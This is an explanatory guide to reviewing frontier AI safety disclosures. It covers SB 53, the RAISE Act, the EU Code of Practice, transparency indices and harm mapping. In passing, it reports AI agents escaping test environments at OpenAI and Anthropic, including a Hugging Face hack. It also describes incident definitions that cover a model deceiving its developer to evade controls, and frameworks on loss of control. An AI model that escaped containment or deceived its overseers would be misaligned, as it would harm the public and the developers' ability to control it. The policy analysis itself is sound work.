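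Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises, and injury or death caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Press accounts of the Hugging Face hack mention no injuries, so it might not meet the definition. The public will learn of reported incidents only through annual summaries that don't name companies, starting in 2027.

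The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This may be the most useful part of the law for a reviewer, because it gives legal weight to statements that developers once published voluntarily. It also makes a company's choice of framework matter more. Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and critics have accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

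The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. The current maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law without facing it.

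### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed the original text and replaced it with the final version. Reviewers should therefore be wary of summaries written before then, and should check later ones against the text. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes fines as "starting at $1 million", but $1 million is the most a court can impose for a first violation under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

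The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, contents for the transparency report, grounds for redaction, and ban on misleading statements, with the same good-faith exemption. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the required frameworks and reports identical. This is true of the reports, but New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how developers handle each subject, whereas California requires only that they describe their approach. The difference could matter if a developer's framework is vague.

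New York departs further from California in how it supervises developers:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to |
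| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay for the oversight office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add reporting duties | No general power for the supervising office | The oversight office may require further reports or publication |

New York's power to add duties could matter most over time. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write rules requiring more disclosure if it decides that this would help safety and transparency. California would need a new statute. The New York office can also pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states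 could use an existing platform for financial regulators to do this securely. Wider sharing would help officials compare companies, but the reports would still be exempt from public records requests.

To prepare for the law, New York's oversight office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, and the unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version that would go well beyond publication. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use.

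### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal policy could undo both state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. By February 2026, it had given no public sign of targeting a particular state law, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. The administration then published a National Policy Framework calling for federal law to override state AI laws, including those on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets.

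Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not an executive order. By its own terms, SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Both laws also allow state offices to let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, if the federal rules are at least as strict, but neither has an equivalent option for the transparency report. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers could again publish as much or as little as they chose, and reviewers would lose the only American rules in this group that require a public report by release day.

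### The EU Code of Practice

In Europe, developers give the fullest account of a model to a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers can show that they comply by signing the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. They can also comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

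Before placing a model on the market, signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report, called the EU Model Report here, for the Commission's AI Office. It must contain:

- **The model.** How it works and how the developer trained it, how people will use it, which versions will be on sale, and how the developer intends it to behave, including its standing instructions.
- **The reasons for release.** A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the safety margin, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and how the company made the decision.
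- **The evidence.** All test results relevant to understanding the risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards.
- **The safeguards.** What they are, how they hold up against people trying to defeat them, their limitations, and how the company protects the model's weights.
- **Outside work.** Reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows, or the reason why no independent evaluator took part.
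- **What comes next.** How the developer expects to improve the model over the following six months, and anything about it that changes the wider picture of risk.

The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. This is a strong requirement because an official can read what the model wrote and judge whether the score is fair.

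The EU Model Report covers nearly every step in the release argument from the previous section, including what would reverse the decision. But while a developer must explain how it reached the decision, it need not name who approved it. The code also lets companies express risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so the report need not contain a numerical limit like the invented developer's limit of two attacks a year.

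The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The developer must normally provide it by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it may allow a delay of up to 15 business days, or about three weeks. The developer must still send an interim version immediately, giving its reasons for release and any changes to the wider risk picture. Google's three-week gap in 2025 would roughly fit the permitted delay for the evidence, but its reasons for release would have been due immediately.

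Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, such as a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better testing method. For their most capable models, they must normally send an update at least every six months, with a list of what changed and why.

The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but signatories may leave out anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The code sets no separate deadline for publication. A European reviewer without access to the AI Office's files may therefore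 learn more from the document a company publishes to comply with California law.

The code's rules on reporting incidents are broader than those in the American laws. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A single user's death could therefore require a report in Europe, though it would be far below California's threshold of 50 casualties. Developers send these reports to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities, but the code does not require them to publish the reports.

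### Enforcement so far

The European duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests, require corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, according to Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026). It has said that for companies that signed the code, it will focus on whether they follow it.

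The AI Office may not have enough staff for this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research by Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

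The summer's hacks have become the first prominent test of these powers. KultureGeek reported that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether any affected European companies, and how the two developers have since changed their risk assessments. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both developers that month, or in January if the decision is delayed.

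Reviewers should describe the status of the case carefully. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that an investigation had begun, but in December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not fined either company, and neither the requests nor the planned proceedings are a finding that either one broke the law.

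The legal dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to a model that is still in testing. The Act has exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

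The code partly supports the Commission's position. Its signatories commit to judging risks acceptable before they proceed with developing a model, as well as before selling it, and to tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout the model's life. But a voluntary code cannot extend the reach of the Act, so the companies could acknowledge these commitments and still contest a fine. If the Commission's reading prevails, developers will have reason to document the risks of testing before a model has a release date. Otherwise, the period in which both companies' models escaped will remain largely outside the EU's reporting rules.

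### What each regime requires

The table shows what a large developer must disclose. The New York column describes the law as it will apply from January 2027, and the European column covers developers that have signed the code.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Basic facts about the model; summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, results and third-party involvement; the safety framework | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries of the framework and the EU Model Report, where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
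| Authority only | Internal-use risk summaries; critical safety incidents | The same, plus contacts for the company's registration | The full EU Model Report and its updates; serious incidents |
| Neither | Full test results; an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable; the names of those who approved the release; the text behind redactions | The same, unless the oversight office adds requirements | The names of those who approved the release; a numerical limit on acceptable risk |

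## Scoring how much a report discloses

After collecting and dating the documents, a reviewer can measure their coverage, meaning which subjects they address and in how much detail. Coverage is separate from whether what they say is sound. Scores let reviewers compare coverage across reports that few people could read side by side. The 22 cards that Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* total about 476,000 words.

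The best-known scoring exercise is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities have rated AI companies since 2023. Its procedure is a good example to follow when scoring a single report.

### From a document to a score

The reviewer starts by choosing a baseline, the list of things a report ought to contain, and this choice can determine the score. A half-page notice that never mentions risk would score 100% against the basic facts that California requires of every frontier developer, but close to zero against the eight links of a release argument.

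A codebook then turns each item on the list into a question that two people would answer alike. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) give every item, or indicator, a name, a definition, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer that would earn it. For the invented ransomware filter, a codebook entry might read:

- **Question.** Does the report state how often testers got past the safeguard?
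- **Point.** The report gives the number of attempts, the number of successes and the version tested.
- **No point.** The report only calls the testing extensive or the filter strong.
- **Withheld.** The developer states that it has the figure and explains why it is not public. Coders count these answers separately.

The last category follows advice in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which recommends that public system cards cover many subjects but allows developers to leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, especially if auditors can see them.

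Loosely worded criteria let companies earn points for disclosing little. In earlier editions of the index, a company could earn the capabilities point with any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition requires the company to disclose which capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

Two people then score the report without seeing each other's marks. For the index, two team members scored 13 companies on 100 indicators each, making 1,300 decisions. They agreed on 89.4% of these and settled the other 138 by discussion. A reviewer should record the agreement rate before this discussion, because it will be 100% once every disagreement is settled.

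The developer should see its scores before they are published, since coders overlook things in a 200-page document. Wan and colleagues gave companies a week for a first reply, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. The average score rose by 9.71 points during this stage, nearly a quarter of the final average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Anyone judging a release should separate out the points a company gained by supplying facts that were missing from its documents on release day.

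Finally, the reviewer publishes every mark with the passage it is based on and the reason for it. Readers can then dispute a particular mark, which is more useful than arguing about the total score.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Raw agreement flatters coders, because two people who marked a report by tossing coins would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

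κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each award a point on half of the indicators. By chance, they would both award it on 25% of the indicators and both withhold it on another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, meaning that they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

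Correcting for chance agreement matters most for reports that disclose little. Suppose two coders each award a point on only 10 of 100 indicators, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, mostly on indicators where neither awards a point, so kappa is only 0.44. Each coder awards only five of the ten points that the other awards.

Wan and colleagues give no kappa for the index. The scores averaged about 31 before companies replied, and if both scorers gave points at that rate, chance agreement would be about 57% and kappa about 0.75. That is respectable, but kappa could be much lower for the companies with the fewest points. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) do report kappa in *Evaluation Cards*. Two of their reviewers sorted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation, with kappas between 0.865 and 0.895 for the categories that allowed only one label.

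A low kappa usually means the codebook is unclear. The coders can find the indicators they disagreed on, rewrite the codebook entries for them and score the report again. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the same rules, but the rules themselves may still be bad.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 on the model itself (including its risks, safeguards and release) and 36 on what happens afterwards (use, monitoring, policies). Each indicator is worth one point.

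For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit a report addressing every indicator. Seven (30%) did so, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, down from 74% a year earlier. The researchers compiled reports from public documents for six more companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and left the remaining ten unscored. One company that declined said it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

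An AI agent helped with the six compiled reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, it found material that people had missed, but it overlooked material they had found for another eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its work.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could use the report to publish facts for the first time, particularly about training. Secretive companies may also be less willing to take part. The scores of Anthropic and xAI are therefore not strictly comparable with those of Google and OpenAI.

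The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. These scores come from different tests, although Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented the latest fall as a decline in disclosure. In 2023 the researchers collected the information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025 they wrote 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged, and added four companies, two of which came last.

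Some of the 17-point drop reflects companies disclosing less, but the evidence does not support treating all of it as lost openness. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, seven lost points, and several stopped disclosing information they had previously given. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

**The frontier developers.** The table sets total scores beside the two groups of five indicators that matter most for a release decision.

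| Company | Total (of 100) | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The total score is a poor guide to how well a company documents dangers. OpenAI ranked below Google and Amazon overall but scored higher than both on risks and safeguards. IBM beat Anthropic by 49 points overall but tied with it on safeguards. At least 31 points of that gap came from the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, where IBM earned all 34 points and Anthropic no more than three.

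Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one. Few companies of any size gave much detail about risk. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

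Wan and colleagues expected a 2026 edition, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The latest scores therefore cover models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced several times.

The researchers expected the next scores to rise because the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but that may take longer than they hoped. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five of these summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* and passed four, but as of March they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. An average of those five grades would look good, so a reviewer comparing companies should also list the ones that published nothing.

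### The AI Transparency Atlas and the effect of weights

Reports would be easier to compare if developers used the same headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Software that searched only for "Intended use" would miss much of what developers wrote about it.

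Mamirov and colleagues then built a scoring scheme from the index and the EU AI Act's list of technical documentation. Unlike the index, the scheme weights its eight sections unequally, with safety weighted most. The table applies those weights to two invented reports. Report A covers everything except dangerous capabilities and safety tests. Report B covers only those two subjects and the developer's safeguards.

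| Section | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 15% | 15 | 0 |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | 6 | 0 |
| Training data | 15% | 15 | 0 |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | 5 | 0 |
| Intended use | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Critical risk | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Safety evaluation | 25% | 0 | 25 |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **55** | **49** |

Report A scores higher, although a reader would learn nothing from it about whether the model is dangerous. If all eight sections counted equally, it would score 75 to Report B's 37.5. But if critical risk and safety evaluation together counted for 50% instead of 45%, with the other weights reduced in proportion, Report B would lead by about 54 to 50. The ranking depends on the weights, and no calculation can show which weights are right. Reviewers should therefore publish the score for each section, and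 could also require a minimum score on the safety sections, however high the total.

For each item, software searches the web for relevant passages, and three language models separately label the coverage as detailed, mentioned or absent. The majority label determines the score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The 50 models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these subjects is worth 4 points per model, or 200 points across all 50.

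At that price, anyone could rescore every model each week, but the scores need checking. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human coders. Three language models that read the same passages can make the same mistake, and a vote among them cannot recover a document that the search missed. The number of subsections in the codebook is also unclear, since the text describes 23 but the published list of weights has 36 rows.

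### One developer, two scores

xAI came joint last in the 2025 index with 14 out of 100. In the Atlas, published the same month, it scored about 80% and was among the leaders.

Weighting alone cannot explain the gap between xAI's scores in the index and the Atlas. In the index, xAI scored zero for both risks and safeguards in the model. In the Atlas, critical risk and safety evaluation carry 45 of the 100 points, so xAI must have earned at least 25 of those 45 to reach 80%. Either its documents had improved or the Atlas's marking was more generous.

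Both are probably true. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025, and xAI submitted no report about it. By the time Mamirov and colleagues did their review, xAI had published a card for Grok 4.1 that covered refusals, attacks on the model and dangerous uses. The two teams also looked for different information. Much of the index concerns computing power, energy, usage figures and company policies, which count for little or nothing in the Atlas. The index gives either full credit or none on each indicator, while the Atlas has a middle grade for subjects that a developer mentions only briefly.

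The 80% seems too high. Mamirov and colleagues gave Anthropic about the same score, although they described its reporting as the most detailed at the level of the whole system. Campsie and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that Grok 4.6, released that August, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. The safest reading is that xAI disclosed very little about the risks of Grok 3 and covered more subjects by Grok 4.1, though perhaps not in much depth.

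### Scoring single results and comparing whole cards

Even a report with good coverage can leave out what readers need to interpret a particular number. Reuel and colleagues assembled 101,955 published test results and checked whether each came with the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairings of a model with a test. For these pairings, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

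The tests themselves were also thinly documented. The median test had 10.7% of the information on a list of 28 fields, which include what a test is meant to measure and its known limitations. Some of these gaps may be in the databases and leaderboards from which Reuel and colleagues drew their results, rather than in the developers' own reports. They show what is missing without using grades or rankings, and warn that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor".

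Campsie and colleagues tried the opposite approach, fitting each model's main findings onto something the size of a Pokémon card. Their website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now covers 28 models from nine developers. They found that little of the material is comparable, because developers often choose different tests. Even when developers choose the same test, they may run different versions of it, with different tools or levels of reasoning effort.

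The card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a capability rating of 99 and the model's results in reasoning and mathematics. These may help an adopter make a shortlist, but the format is less suited to judging a release because it favours information that can be expressed as a number. Campsie and colleagues acknowledge that a claim such as OpenAI's "most aligned model" is much harder to compare than a coding score.

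Other instruments each cover one part of the record in more depth. They include the STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, a study of reporting on social impact, and several scorecards for safety frameworks.

### Reviews against a general standard

A reviewer can also use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a baseline from general risk management. It groups an organisation's work under four functions: govern (set responsibilities), map (identify risks in context), measure and manage. For each function, the reviewer asks what the developer's documents show.

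An early example is *AI Governance and Accountability*, in which Priyanshu, Maurya and Hong (2024) examined Anthropic's Claude under the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. They credited Anthropic with defining its own safety levels but found no clear mechanism for holding anyone accountable. They also noted that Anthropic claimed to have reduced hallucinations but had not released the test data, so outsiders could not check the claim. They thought Anthropic's main test for social bias, which dated from 2022, might be out of date.

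A reviewer working this way can notice problems that no checklist covers. Priyanshu and colleagues looked at privacy policies and what Anthropic's business partners might do with data, neither of which is part of a typical system card. The weakness is that the NIST framework is written for organisations managing their own risks and does not specify what a published card must contain. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) compared system cards with the framework's aims and noted that no common format exists for putting those aims into practice.

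Without a format or a codebook, much of the assessment depends on the reviewer's judgment. Priyanshu and colleagues called Anthropic's engagement with outside groups limited compared with its competitors', but another reader of the same documents could reasonably disagree. They also mixed findings about missing information with objections to Anthropic's methods, such as its use of a written set of principles to train Claude. Both kinds of criticism are legitimate, but only the first is about disclosure. A reviewer who wants to score reports with the NIST framework should first turn its general aims into specific questions and have two people answer them.

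### What a high score is worth

The main weakness of disclosure scores is that companies can earn points for disclosing poor evidence. IBM earned the single point for risk evaluation by listing seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, for harms such as deception, violence and leaking personal information. Anthropic earned the same point for Claude 4, although the Future of Life Institute had counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4 alone. The index also gives points to companies that say they lack a piece of information and name the supplier that has it, which is honest but still leaves the reader without the information.

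Companies can also write their reports to get a higher score. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reply that their scheme rewards specific methods and results over general statements. That gives companies less to gain from empty answers, but a long and precise account of a test that was far too easy would still count as "detailed".

The case for scoring disclosure is that nobody can judge evidence until the developer discloses it. In the 2025 index, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers, however carefully the company designed the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats documentation as a way to make outside scrutiny easier, which is a more modest role than proving a model safe.

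Scoring can also lead companies to disclose more. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues say that some of them did so because of the index. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

Low scores on risks and safeguards are therefore more conclusive than high ones, if the coders searched properly. xAI's zeros mean that it published no case for releasing Grok 3 that outsiders could examine, so the release was unsupported. IBM's 100% on risks means only that it published something on each point, and a reviewer still has to check whether its tests were any good.

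## Finding the harms a report leaves out

A disclosure score drops only when a report leaves out something the scorer thought to list. A developer could earn every point on weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards without addressing whether its model leaks personal data or makes more mistakes in Swahili than in English. To find such gaps, a reviewer should list possible harms before reading the report, so that the developer's choice of subjects does not influence the list.

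### Mapping a report against a list of harms

A good starting point is a published classification of harms, such as the seven dimensions of social impact described below or the systemic risks in the EU code. The reviewer then adds harms that the model's likely users could suffer or cause, and harms known from past incidents. For each harm, the reviewer searches the whole record, including the safety framework and the usage policy, because a developer may explain in one document why it left a harm out of another.

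If the search finds no results for a harm, the developer may not have tested for it, may have tested without publishing the results, or may have judged it out of scope. If nobody ran a test, the people who approved the release knew little more about the risk than the public does. A developer that kept its results private may have made a well-informed decision, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. When a developer judges a harm out of scope, it usually gives a reason, which a reviewer can dispute.

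The table shows part of such a map for the invented developer that released a model with a filter against ransomware.

| Harm | What the reviewer finds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Results of 200 attempts before the filter and 200 after | Reported |
| Stalking | The developer answers a question by admitting that nobody had considered it | Not tested |
| Bias in sorting job applications | Nothing at release, but eight months later staff publish results from before the release | Tested but not published |
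| Election propaganda | The safety framework leaves it to the usage policy | Judged out of scope |
| Energy use | Nothing, and the developer does not reply | Unexplained |

"Unexplained" will probably be the most common entry for missing harms, because developers rarely say they skipped a test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and found none that openly disclosed a missing evaluation.

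A reviewer can sometimes learn more from other sources. For example, Help Net Security reported that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. A reviewer can look for each tester's findings in the card and ask about any that are missing. Results published later can also show which kind of gap it was, if the developer dates the tests. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model.

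### Seven dimensions of social impact

Reuel and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, conducted the largest study so far of what developers publish about ordinary social harms. Besides the 186 release reports, they collected 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

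They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions:

- **0:** nothing about an evaluation
- **1:** a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- **2:** a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with too little about the method
- **3:** enough detail to understand the test and put the result in context

For environmental and financial costs, a developer could earn a 1 by giving technical details, such as the type of chip, from which a reader could estimate the cost. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85.4% of them.

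First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. These figures exaggerate the difference because a developer's release report scored zero on every dimension it left out, while a third-party source was scored only on the dimensions it set out to study. The release reports contained some information in 429 of 1,302 possible cases (186 reports times seven dimensions). They averaged about 1.7 in those cases, still well below the third-party average.

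The 0.77 also seems to include material that developers published later. Going by the study's quarterly averages, the 186 release reports alone averaged about 0.56, which is the better figure for judging what outsiders knew on release day.

The table shows how many release reports had nothing on each dimension, and the average scores of four frontier developers.

| Dimension | Reports with nothing | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
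|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs of building and running the model | 54% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
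| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| **Average** | **67%** | **0.51** | **1.30** | **1.18** | **0.74** |

Each average gives the seven dimensions equal weight. Anthropic's is (1.22 + 1.33 + 0.67 + 0 + 0.11 + 0.22 + 0) / 7, or 0.51. Meta's average came close to Google's mainly because of Meta's environmental reporting. Without that dimension, Meta would have averaged 0.92. xAI scored zero on all seven dimensions.

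Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the people who label training data and moderate content. This work can be badly paid and can expose people to disturbing material. The researchers also found no third-party evaluations of these workers' conditions.

Reuel and colleagues report that environmental reporting fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, but much of the fall came earlier. Their quarterly figures average 1.71 for 2022, 0.58 for 2023, 0.65 for 2024 and 0.23 for the first nine months of 2025. The 2022 figure covers only 17 models, and a larger share of them than in later years may have come from universities and non-profits, which report more on the environment than companies do.

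The evidence that bias reporting has declined is more mixed. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. But across all developers, the average for bias rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. The average for all seven dimensions also rose, from 0.28 in the second quarter to 0.66 in the third, although the third quarter covers only 11 models.

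Like other disclosure scores, these measure whether a test is reported and in how much detail, not whether it was sound. The researchers also excluded tests that developers ran jointly with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because those tests covered subjects like biological weapons. Anthropic's score of 0.51 is therefore consistent with its long chapters on dangerous capabilities.

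### Missing methods and missing incentives

A report may leave out a harm because nobody knows how to measure it, or because the developer gains nothing by reporting it. To find out which, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people: five from companies, two from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society group. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their accounts help explain some of the scores.

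Several people described problems with methods. A company employee said designing new ways to measure social impact took a lot of time. A university researcher thought bias depended too much on context for existing tests to capture it. Another company employee said sensitive content was easier to define and measure once testers had chosen a particular culture. This may be one reason developers report on sensitive content most consistently.

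Others gave commercial or political reasons. One said companies reported nothing on the environment because it had become "a touchy subject" and they did not want to look bad. Another said their company gave bias some attention but downplayed it in the current political climate. The same person said such evaluations often ran only if they helped sell the product, affected business metrics or were legally required.

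A reviewer can test these explanations by checking what outsiders have measured. Reuel and colleagues' data contain 465 third-party entries on bias and 386 on unequal performance, most of them detailed. The tests behind them may be imperfect, but a developer that publishes nothing on these subjects can't simply blame a lack of tests.

Developers have reported their models' environmental impact in the past, so they can do so again. However, to calculate emissions from energy use, they need to know where the data centre is, and one interviewee said that some computing suppliers would not disclose even its postcode. A developer could still publish how many chips it used and for how long.

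The researchers attribute the gaps on privacy and labour to a lack of reliable methods. That seems too generous to developers on labour, since they need no new method to publish how many people labelled their data, in which countries and for what pay. Privacy is harder to assess because testers have to find out what a model has memorised from its training data, but the study includes 162 third-party entries on privacy too.

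### Why weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control come first

Developers leave other harms out of their safety frameworks deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes an emerging consensus on three subjects:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- advanced cyberattacks
- autonomous behaviour, such as a model acting against human intentions or rapidly improving itself

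Every member's framework covers at least two of them. Release reports present the tests that these frameworks require, so the reports concentrate on the same subjects. The American legal definitions of catastrophic risk encourage this focus.

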